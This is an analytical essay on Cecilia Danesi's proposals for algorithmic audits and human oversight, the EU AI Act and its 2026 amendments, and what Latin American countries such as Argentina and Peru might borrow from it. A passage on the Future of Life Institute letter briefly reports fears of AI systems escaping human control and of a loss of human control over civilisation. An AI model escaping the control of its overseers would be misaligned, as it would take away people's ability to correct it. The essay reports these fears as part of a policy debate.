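Danesi compares algorithmic audits to the outside review of company accounts. Danesi (2025) wrote in *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la 'algocracia'*, an article for the Telefónica Foundation's magazine *Telos*, that independent teams from several disciplines should examine high-risk systems. She wants them to assess a system's social and legal effects as well as its technical workings, especially in justice, health, security and public administration. In their brief, Danesi and Torres Jarrín specify that auditors should look for discrimination, unfavourable treatment of vulnerable or minority groups, and unreliable or unrepresentative data.

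She also teaches the subject. UPSA's *Derechos digitales y auditorías algorítmicas* (2026), the guide to her compulsory course for 2026–27, has a unit on impact assessments and audits that covers their methodology, how to draw them up and which bodies carry them out. Another unit deals with designing and running agencies to supervise AI. Students should finish the course able to audit algorithms. None of its six units is on statistics or programming, however, and students are assessed on an individual written assignment, so most would probably need a technical colleague to run the comparisons. (The guide also dates Danesi's TEDx talk, to an event in Comodoro Rivadavia, Argentina, in 2020.)

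The AI Act does not generally require independent audits. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)* explains that providers do this themselves for most of the listed uses, while some biometric systems need an outside body. A company that makes hiring software, for example, reviews its own quality management, documentation and design process, then signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements. It must examine its data for possible bias, but no outsider has to confirm the findings before the software goes on sale.

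The brief also mentions the Act's "fundamental rights impact assessment", which some organisations that use high-risk systems must carry out. These include public bodies and lenders that score customers' credit, but not ordinary private companies that filter CVs.

One practical reason for relying on self-assessment is a shortage of outside assessors. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in 2025, it cited delays in designating assessment bodies and a lack of technical standards. Compulsory outside audits would face both problems. Accountants can check a balance sheet against detailed rules, but European law sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups. Article 4a also bars companies that use sensitive data to test for bias from giving "other parties" access to that data, which, read literally, could exclude an independent auditor.

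New York City has tried something closer to Danesi's proposal, and her brief cites it as an example. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, and they can easily avoid an audit if the authorities don't know which systems they use.

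### Whether human reviewers correct biased advice

Danesi's remaining safeguard is human control. In *Telos*, she wrote that no important decision should rest exclusively with an algorithm, and asked for public disclosure of where institutions and essential services use AI. According to Sáenz Leandro's review, her book had already linked the two ideas. The review reduces the book's approach to a formula: human control plus a right to information equals a right to informed decisions.

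Recent experiments give little reason to trust human control on its own. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations. With no advice or neutral advice, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system's advice favoured one race, participants also favoured candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

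People do sometimes correct a system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. The workers had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could often see what the score had missed. The participants in the hiring experiment had little besides the CVs and the recommendation, which may be why they deferred to the recommendation.

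A reviewer who approves every recommendation would satisfy Danesi's rule as she words it, since the decision would not rest exclusively with the algorithm. Under the GDPR, that reviewer could leave an applicant worse off, because the company might argue that the decision was no longer solely automated and that it owed the applicant no explanation. The Court of Justice limited this argument in *SCHUFA* (2023), which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act would limit the argument further.

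The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can recognise their own tendency to defer to the machine and can override its output. But a reviewer who handles one scholarship application at a time cannot see that 40 winners have come from one group and 10 from the other. She would need running totals for each group and the authority to halt the awards when the totals diverge.

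## The EU AI Act and what Latin America should take from it

Danesi gave her clearest verdict on the AI Act to Silicon Republic in September 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the text. She called it a "breakthrough" and supported its central idea of sorting AI systems by the harm they could do and regulating each group accordingly. She favoured this approach because it lets the law focus on a system's social impact "independently of technological advancements". She also warned that lawmakers were trying to regulate something they did not know and that was growing every day.

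### The four levels of risk

The Act bans uses at its top level. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices. One is social scoring, such as a city denying a family housing benefit because a computer rated the parents badly for their online behaviour.

The next level, high risk, includes software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores people's credit. Companies may sell and use these systems if they meet duties on data, documentation and human oversight. At the third level, the Act requires only openness, so a company must let customers know when they are talking to a chatbot. Most AI, such as spam filters, falls into the lowest level and faces almost no new rules.

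The social media feed, Danesi's main example of an "invisible" system, is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the largest platforms' recommendation systems, but the final text left them out. The Act does ban harmful manipulation, and it treats systems designed to sway voters as high-risk. Otherwise, feeds fall mostly under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their feeds create and to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling.

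### Data duties aimed at bias

Article 10 is the part of the Act closest to Danesi's concern about how AI systems are trained. Providers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. In the warehouse example, the software's provider would have to notice that nearly all the past supervisors were men.

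Article 15 covers the learning part of her P.E.A. formula. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that its biased results become future training data, as happened with the recruiters' clicks. Providers must also consider what their data are supposed to measure. Doing so might have exposed the mistake in the American hospital software.

The rules are weaker against bias introduced by the programmer. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its results, so a filter that only follows rules written by a person, such as the one against career breaks, may fall outside the Act. Danesi would still call it an algorithm, and discrimination law would still apply to it.

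The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to check for bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to organisations that use AI and to systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits. These extra checks are voluntary, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out, so a company that suspects the results would be embarrassing can choose not to run them.

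### When the rules apply

The EU introduced the Act in stages and then changed the later ones. These are the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's account.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, but its main duties do not yet apply |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans; duty to promote AI literacy |
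| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models; deadline for countries to name supervisors |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
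| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the rules on hiring and credit would have started. The Parliament and Council gave much the same reasons for the delay as the Commission had, and added that companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. In 2023 Danesi had asked for a law that people could apply to the facts, without "utopian and bureaucratic mandates", and the Act's rules on high-risk systems did not meet that standard by their first deadline.

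The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to sell hiring software that may never have to meet the data requirements.

### Danesi's view after the Act was adopted

Danesi gave a lecture on the Act in Salamanca, but only its title is on record, so it can't show whether she had second thoughts about the law. At the master's summer school in May 2024, García del Blanco taught the session on the Act, while Danesi and Torres Jarrín taught one on international organisations, according to UPSA. Her later view appears in her chapter in the 2025 SELA volume, where she described the Act as one of the most ambitious regulatory frameworks in the world and summarised its risk levels without objecting to them.

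CELE (2025), a freedom of expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, is more critical. It found that risk-based laws mention human rights but often leave them in the background. This is a fair criticism of the AI Act, which borrows much of its structure from product safety law. Companies owe most of their duties under the Act to regulators, and a person rejected by a system gets little beyond the right to an explanation and to complain. Danesi argues that classification by risk follows social impact. That is true of how the Act chooses which systems to regulate, but much less true of what it does for the people affected.

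### Models with no single use

Language models are harder to classify by risk because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models, but lawmakers added some after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training content and give information to companies that build on them. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test for serious dangers and reduce them.

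This threshold measures computing power, which is a poor guide to social impact. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold, although the Commission can still designate such a model individually. Danesi hoped for a classification that works independently of technical progress, and this threshold does not provide one.

The ordinary risk levels apply again once someone uses the model for a particular task. Suppose a personnel manager pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. That is a high-risk use, and under Article 25 an organisation that uses a general system this way can become its provider, with the provider's duties. The manager's company would then be responsible for training data it has never seen. The developer has to cooperate, but can avoid much of that duty by stating clearly that nobody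 may use its system for high-risk purposes.

The developer's duties do not fill the gap. The EU's 2025 code of practice for the most powerful models names four risks developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, although developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks. Classifying these models by use still makes sense, but it can make the company least able to prevent bias responsible for preventing it.

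### Sexual images and liability

UPSA's course guide *Violencia digital e IA generativa* schedules Danesi's compulsory course on digital violence for February to June 2027. The course covers fabricated news and its effects on elections, as well as fabricated pornography, which the guide treats mainly as a women's rights issue. The original Act only required people to disclose that such images were artificial, which does little to help the women shown in them.

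Lawmakers went further and banned AI nudification tools after users of Grok, the assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The ban began on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers realistic sexual images of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general image generators can also break the law if they have no reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.

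The ban probably doesn't reach a teenager who uses an app at home, because the Act exempts purely personal use. Another EU law, Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, requires countries by June 2027 to criminalize creating and publishing such images when this is likely to cause serious harm.

Danesi's master's thesis examined liability for harm caused by AI, using autonomous vehicles as its case. EU law has since made it easier for victims of such harm to claim compensation. Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

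That should help the cyclist hit by a driverless car. The directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, though, not discrimination, so it won't help the woman at the bottom of an automated ranking. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to claim for other harms from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Acting early and slowing down

"Now, it is late," Danesi told Silicon Republic. "But if we keep waiting, it will be too late." David Collingridge described this problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, lawmakers can change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too many people depend on it for lawmakers to change it easily. Danesi accepts that both problems exist but still prefers to act.

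The AI Act's history gives her some support. Its drafters did not foresee ChatGPT in the first draft or the demand for nudification apps in the final text. But once the Act existed, lawmakers could amend it quickly. They took more than three years to pass the original law and only about nine months to pass the amendments, including the new ban. They postponed the high-risk rules just as quickly, so easy amendment can also weaken a law.

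Danesi had no such sympathy for the Future of Life Institute's open letter, if that is what she meant by "ridiculous letters". Its signatories wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, arguing that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. They feared a flood of propaganda, job losses and eventually the loss of human control over civilisation. They also asked for independent audits, dedicated regulators and liability for harm caused by AI. Danesi has called for audits and supervisory bodies herself.

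Her stated objection was that AI attracts some of the highest investment of any industry. This correctly suggested that the leading laboratories would not pause, but it doesn't show that a pause was a bad idea. Money also hinders the rules she prefers. In *The Rise of AI Authorities?*, Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026) write that lobbying by technology companies, other industries and member states won significant concessions in the AI Act. Danesi could have used the better objection that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues made in 2023, that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from people whom existing systems were already harming.

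The calls continued in October 2025, when the same institute organised a statement against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. By late 2026 such demands had appeared in proposed legislation as well as open letters, but no major power had imposed a general pause.

Others quoted in the Argentine press share Danesi's scepticism. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who directs a digital ethics centre at Yale, said that people should adopt AI intelligently and critically rather than try to slow it (Fontevecchia, 2026, *Luciano Floridi*). Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, sees "no evidence" that the technology endangers humanity (Menghini, 2026, *No hay evidencia*). The signatories would answer that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is conclusive, which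 is also why Danesi wants laws early.

### Her SELA chapter on the United Nations and Latin America

Danesi asked whether Latin America should follow Europe before the European Commission had proposed the AI Act. In a 2020 introduction to AI and law, she headed a passage on the European initiative with the question of whether it was an example to follow.

In her SELA chapter, published in July 2025 and based on a class she had given, she turns first to the United Nations, which she considers the right place to build worldwide rules. She gives most weight to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which more than 190 countries have endorsed. She values its practical tools, including an assessment of a system's ethical impact before and after release and a tool that helps governments find gaps in their laws and institutions. However, the recommendation is not binding, so governments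 can endorse it without acting on it.

Danesi says many Latin American countries lack suitable laws and people trained in programming, data analysis or algorithmic audits, and risk importing systems they cannot evaluate. She also points to unstable political institutions, poor coordination between ministries, and governments that tend to digitise services before assessing the dangers.

Danesi bases her proposals on human rights, including those in the inter-American treaties, whereas the AI Act starts from product safety. She wants clear laws that cover both the state and companies and give victims redress. She also wants each country to have an autonomous agency that can audit systems, and the region to negotiate jointly through bodies such as SELA and Mercosur. She treats the AI Act as one foreign example among several, so she seems to think Latin America should learn from Europe without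 copying it.

The agency is the weak point in Danesi's proposal, because a country without auditors or stable institutions will struggle to create an independent body staffed by auditors. She also does not explain who would pay for it or protect it from the next government.

### The case for and against the European model

Borrowing from the EU AI Act saves a small country work, because it can take over definitions and lists of dangerous uses that European lawmakers spent years negotiating. Latin American companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU must follow the Act anyway, and following one set of rules is cheaper than following two. CELE expects the first binding laws of this kind to shape later ones, so neighbouring countries that start from the same text could also cooperate more easily.

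Latin American countries have followed the EU's lead before, on data protection. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate, and Argentina has had that status since 2003. Copying the AI Act brings no comparable benefit.

The main argument against copying the EU AI Act in Latin America is that it would be hard to enforce. Saverino and colleagues expect countries in the region to pass broad laws modelled on Europe's and then adapt them to small budgets and limited institutions. They consider the Act too complex and demanding to serve as a universal template. In *Gobernanza tecnológica adaptable*, Sánchez Rojas also describes fragile legal frameworks and deep institutional gaps in the region. Europe has also struggled with enforcement. About a year after the deadline for naming supervisors, the Future of Privacy Forum listed only five countries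 with a fully notified contact point and three more awaiting a final national decision. In November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban on sexual images, The Brussels Times reported.

A country can save money by giving the job to an existing body. The bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024, for example, would have the data protection authority coordinate sector regulators. That authority would be less independent, in Danesi's sense, than a new agency, but it already has staff and offices.

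A harder problem is that the state itself may do the harm. Sáenz Leandro suggested that Danesi could have written more in her book about how governments, in their eagerness to modernise, expand corporate surveillance at their citizens' expense. In 2019, for example, Buenos Aires connected street cameras to a facial recognition system meant to find fugitives. Police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days because the fugitive list contained his details instead of those of another man with the same name. In 2022 a judge suspended the system after finding that officials had requested biometric data on people who were not on the list.

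The AI Act would be an uncertain defence against this. It restricts live facial recognition by police but allows exceptions, and it doesn't cover national security. A government that wanted more surveillance could copy the exceptions and neglect the supervision. In Buenos Aires, a civil society group provided the check by going to court under the constitution and existing privacy law.

### Argentina and Peru

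Argentina still appears to have no general AI law, and regulation was an open question when Menghini interviewed Ditzend in October 2026. Its data protection act of 2000 contains a rule much like Danesi's on human control. Courts and public authorities may not judge a person's conduct based solely on a computerised profile, and any decision that breaks this rule is void. The rule does not bind banks or private employers. Meanwhile, the state has been expanding its own use of AI. In July 2024, the security ministry created a unit to monitor social media, analyse camera footage and predict crimes.

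Peru has gone much further towards the European model. It passed a short law promoting AI in 2023 and followed it in September 2025 with a detailed regulation that prohibits some uses and places duties on high-risk ones, including hiring and credit. The duties take effect gradually, sector by sector. A secretariat within the prime minister's office oversees the rules, so the government supervises its own use of AI, whereas Danesi recommends an autonomous agency.

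The list of banned practices and the duty to check data for bias are probably the most useful parts of the AI Act for a country in Argentina's position, and the cheapest to adopt. Argentina could also extend its existing rule on profiles to employers and lenders, and require public bodies to disclose which systems they use. Standards and conformity assessments can wait until Europe's are working. Civil society groups would also need a clear right to sue on behalf of people who don't know that a system has harmed them. Without a lawsuit of this kind, the Buenos Aires cameras might have stayed on.
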